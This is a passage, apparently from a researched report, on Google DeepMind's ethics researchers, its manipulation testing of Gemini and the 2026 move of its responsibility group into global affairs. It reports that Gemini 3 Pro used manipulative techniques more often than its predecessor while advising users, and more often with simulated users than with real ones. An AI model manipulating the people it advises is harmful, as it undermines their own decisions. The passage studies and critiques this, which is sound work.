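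A later study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) evaluated human-like behaviour over multi-turn conversations. Google adopted its method for a different purpose, testing Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation. In those tests, one chatbot played a user who had to make a decision while Gemini advised it, an approach Google credited to the study. This credit does not show that Google adopted a rule about human-likeness.

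Testers can run thousands of conversations with simulated users cheaply and without exposing anyone to manipulation. But Akbulut and colleagues, who included Ibrahim, found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with real ones, so testers who relied on simulation alone could get the rate wrong.

The Frontier Safety Framework has no threshold for human-like behaviour, but it deals only with significant and severe risks. A rule against claiming to have feelings would fit better in Gemini's ordinary behaviour policies, so its absence from the framework is not evidence that Google lacks one.

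### Whether the research changes products

The manipulation work is the best documented evidence against the common objection that ethics research inside companies produces papers but doesn't affect products. About 17 months after El-Sayed and colleagues published their paper, Google DeepMind had made manipulation a formal risk category. Staff now test for it, and a model that reaches the threshold has to go through the framework's approval procedure. This changed how the company decides on releases, though only part of the credit could belong to people in HEART.

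The strongest evidence for the objection comes from the same tests. Versions of Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when instructed only to help the user reach a decision. By the standard of the 2024 paper, in which manipulation is objectionable in itself, the newer model was worse. Google judged the model acceptable to release because it had not reached any of the framework's critical thresholds. It promised to keep monitoring the behaviour and explore further mitigations, but did not report changing the model in response.

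Google can reasonably argue that how often a model uses manipulative techniques turned out to be a poor guide to how much it influences people. But this only answers the concern about outcomes. Someone who thinks people have a claim not to be manipulated, as both the 2024 paper and the four-party account suggest, would still want to know why a higher rate was acceptable.

An earlier launch also supports the sceptics, though less directly. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a key safety report, which critics said broke its commitments to the US government and at an international summit. Nothing connects this dispute over publishing safety evidence to HEART, but it suggests that a public safety commitment may not be enough to delay a launch.

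On this evidence, the objection is wrong about testing but still reasonable about products. Research by people close to HEART helped change what Google measures, but for Gemini 3 Pro, the measurements led to no reported change in what users received.

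## Google moves the responsibility group out of DeepMind, August to December 2026

In August 2026, about 90 people at Google DeepMind worked on AI responsibility under Helen King. They tested models for severe risks and studied how chatbots affect their users. Late that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move the group to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy, in early September. HEART may have moved with it, but the available accounts do not mention the team, and Google does not seem to have announced which part of the company it now belongs to.

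### The change of leadership

The transfer followed a change in Google DeepMind's leadership. On 5 August, Google published two messages to staff, from Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Chair of Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, became Senior Vice President of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai, and remained Google's Chief AI Architect. He now oversees Gemini development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams.

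Hassabis handed over day-to-day operations but still advises on models and research. Neither message mentioned safety work, the responsibility group or the review councils.

Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left at the same time. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that staff in London were shocked and that some wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave the company altogether.

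The change matters for ethics work partly because of how Hassabis had handled the Pentagon contract. Turner had criticised him for relying on trust and a seat at the table, and the value of that seat depends on how much influence Hassabis has. He still has the seat, but a Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind.

Kavukcuoglu took over a laboratory under commercial pressure. Google had delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because it trailed rivals in areas such as coding, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people. Under Hassabis, DeepMind had pursued a wider range of research than its competitors. Some of the leaders who left in August had given their staff unusual freedom to do research that didn't feed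 directly into Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams. There is no evidence that HEART was one of them, but its research doesn't feed directly into Gemini either.

On 6 August Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff at a laboratory-wide meeting that day-to-day work would stay the same and that several nontechnical teams would move out of DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure. Cai did not name the teams. The responsibility group was probably one of them, although "nontechnical" describes a team of philosophers and social scientists better than it describes people who test models for weapons risks.

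### The transfer to global affairs

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reviewed the internal email that announced the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that the Journal also saw discussions on an internal message board. Both pieces summarize the Journal's article, and they agree on the main points.

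The group was best known for testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which broadly means finding out how much a model could help someone build or use weapons of these kinds. If the group still runs these tests, some of the evidence for releasing a Gemini model now comes from a division that also lobbies governments about AI.

The group also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. This is the part of its work closest to HEART's research on assistants.

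Other safety staff reportedly stayed in DeepMind. *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an anonymous Daily News summary and a weak source, lists teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security as remaining there. ASAT was probably among them, because its work on misalignment and on controlling AI agents depends on close contact with the models. But "model behaviour" could refer to the people who write the rules for Gemini's behaviour. ReDI, which appears to be part of the responsibility organisation, did some of that writing, so it is unclear whether model policy writing moved, stayed or was split between the two places.

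### Independence and access

Members of the group told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. They feared that with less access to developers, they might not know which research questions to ask. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) mentions a further worry that the group would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

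To illustrate the worry about access, suppose Gemini's developers decide to train the model to match its user's mood. A researcher who works alongside them might hear of this while it is still a proposal and could start studying how it affects people who are already depressed. A researcher in another division might not find out until the finished model arrives for testing. They could still do the study, but the developers would have much less time to act on it.

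Independence is more complicated, because the group could be too close to either organisation. Global affairs has to persuade governments, and a finding that chatbots harm some users could be awkward for colleagues lobbying on that subject. But Kavukcuoglu's job is to put Gemini back in the lead, so testers inside DeepMind worked for an organisation that wanted to release the model quickly. Banks separate their risk officers from their traders to avoid a similar conflict. Avoiding that conflict is probably the best argument for the transfer, though it would be stronger if Google had moved the group somewhere with no stake in the results.

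Google told the Journal that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". King and Google also said that the group would keep its remit, access to computing and headcount, and would continue to publish externally.

These assurances answer some of the concerns. With enough computing power, the group can keep running large tests, and if it keeps publishing, outside experts can check at least part of its work. But the promise of continued publication doesn't specify who approves each paper or whether lobbyists see it first. None of the four assurances covers the staff's most specific concern, which was whether they would know what Gemini's developers were working on.

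Some staff were alarmed enough to ask to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind. Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech. Shopifreaks reports only that some of those who asked were turned down, so others may have succeeded. Neither gives numbers. Refusing transfers would have helped Google keep its promise on headcount, but it also left unhappy researchers to choose between global affairs and resignation. Daily News mentions fears that people would leave but doesn't name anyone who did.

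These accounts describe what people expected before the move, and there is little evidence of how it has worked since. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon covered weapons tests, so the company was still publishing on the subject. But staff may have done that work before September, and the report doesn't show whether King's group can still see what developers are planning.

### An earlier ethics team in global affairs

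Google had previously had an AI ethics team in its global affairs division. The Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN, was part of the division's office of compliance and integrity and reviewed internal projects against Google's AI Principles. In early 2024, Wired reported on the team's restructuring in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

RESIN had about 30 people and carried out more than 500 reviews in the year before the restructuring, according to BTW Media. That is roughly one review per person every three weeks if the work was shared equally. This suggests that a team in global affairs could examine many projects, but the count doesn't measure how thorough the reviews were or how many projects changed as a result.

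Then Jen Gennai, who had founded RESIN, suddenly left her role as its leader. Google moved 90% of the staff to trust and safety, a department that fights abuse of Google's services, and left 10%, or about three people on a team of 30, where they were. Wired's sources said nobody appeared to have lost their job. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but, according to OODA Loop, declined to give details.

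In 2026 Google again promised that a reorganisation would strengthen the work. The RESIN case gives some reason to ask for specifics. It is weaker evidence about the effect of working in global affairs, because RESIN was already in that division and most of its staff moved to another department within it. RESIN's job was also different, because a reviewer can assess a project from the documents its team submits, while a researcher looking for new kinds of harm needs to know what developers are considering before there is anything to submit.

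The case also supports part of Google's defence. Trust and safety was in global affairs in early 2024, and Pichai told employees that other responsibility teams had joined it by that April. If trust and safety is still there, King's group has joined a division that already had staff doing related work, and Google's claim to be bringing teams closer together is literally true. But the move has also put King's group further from the model builders, which was the problem Pichai meant to solve in 2024 by moving the Responsible AI teams to DeepMind.

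### The Responsibility and Safety Council

The transfer leaves the position of the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) uncertain. In March 2026 Google DeepMind listed Lila Ibrahim and King as the council's co-chairs, and no later source confirms or updates that. The reports of the August reorganisation do not mention the council.

If King moved with the group and kept the chair, one of the two people leading DeepMind's main ethics review now works outside DeepMind. The council could become a little more willing to object to a project, since King would no longer be a colleague of the people proposing it, but its advice could equally become easier to ignore. Kirsch's complaint about the lack of outside checks would still apply, because global affairs is part of Google.

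The staff who prepare the council's assessments may matter more than its chairs. If the Emerging Impacts Team was among the 90 people who moved, its reviewers now have to keep in touch with model teams from another division. If it stayed, the council may now depend on reviewers who no longer work under King.

### Where HEART went

No source dated after the move places HEART in either organisation. The older evidence points in both directions.

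HEART may well have moved to global affairs. In 2024 it was part of R2, and a responsibility research group would naturally belong to King's organisation. The 90 people included researchers who studied chatbots and their users, not only reviewers and policy writers. The assurance about external publication also suggests that some of them publish, as HEART's members do.

HEART may also have stayed in DeepMind. Its 2024 advert listed "Responsibility" as a partner team, so HEART may have been outside that team. Some research groups must have stayed, because staff asked to join them. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI also listed Gabriel's affiliation as Google DeepMind in a biography for its 2026–27 colloquium. That academic year began after the transfer, but the institute could have written the biography earlier.

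R2 may also have split. It was an interdisciplinary group, and Google could have sent the people who ran tests to global affairs and kept the philosophers in DeepMind, or the reverse. The RESIN case shows that Google is willing to divide even a small team. R2 may also have changed or disappeared between the 2024 advert and August 2026, in which case the name R2 is little help in working out where HEART sat just before the move.

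HEART seems somewhat more likely to have moved than to have stayed, mainly because of its place in R2. The evidence for this is weak, and a single dated statement from a team member would outweigh all of it. New papers may not settle the question quickly, because researchers often list the affiliation they had when they did the work.

HEART's evaluation work would probably suffer least from a move, since a team can test a finished model from another division if it has the computing power. Planning would suffer most, because it depends on early conversations with engineers. Gabriel's 2020 argument implies that planning is also where ethicists are most needed. In return, HEART, whose duties also included policy work, would be closer to the people who decide what Google asks of governments.

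DeepMind kept some research on AI and society even if HEART left. The DeepMind Institute launched in September 2026, the month of the transfer, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at the company, began leading research on AGI and society that year. Either effort could cover the questions HEART studies, but neither has a documented tie to the team, and there is no evidence that Google meant either to replace it.
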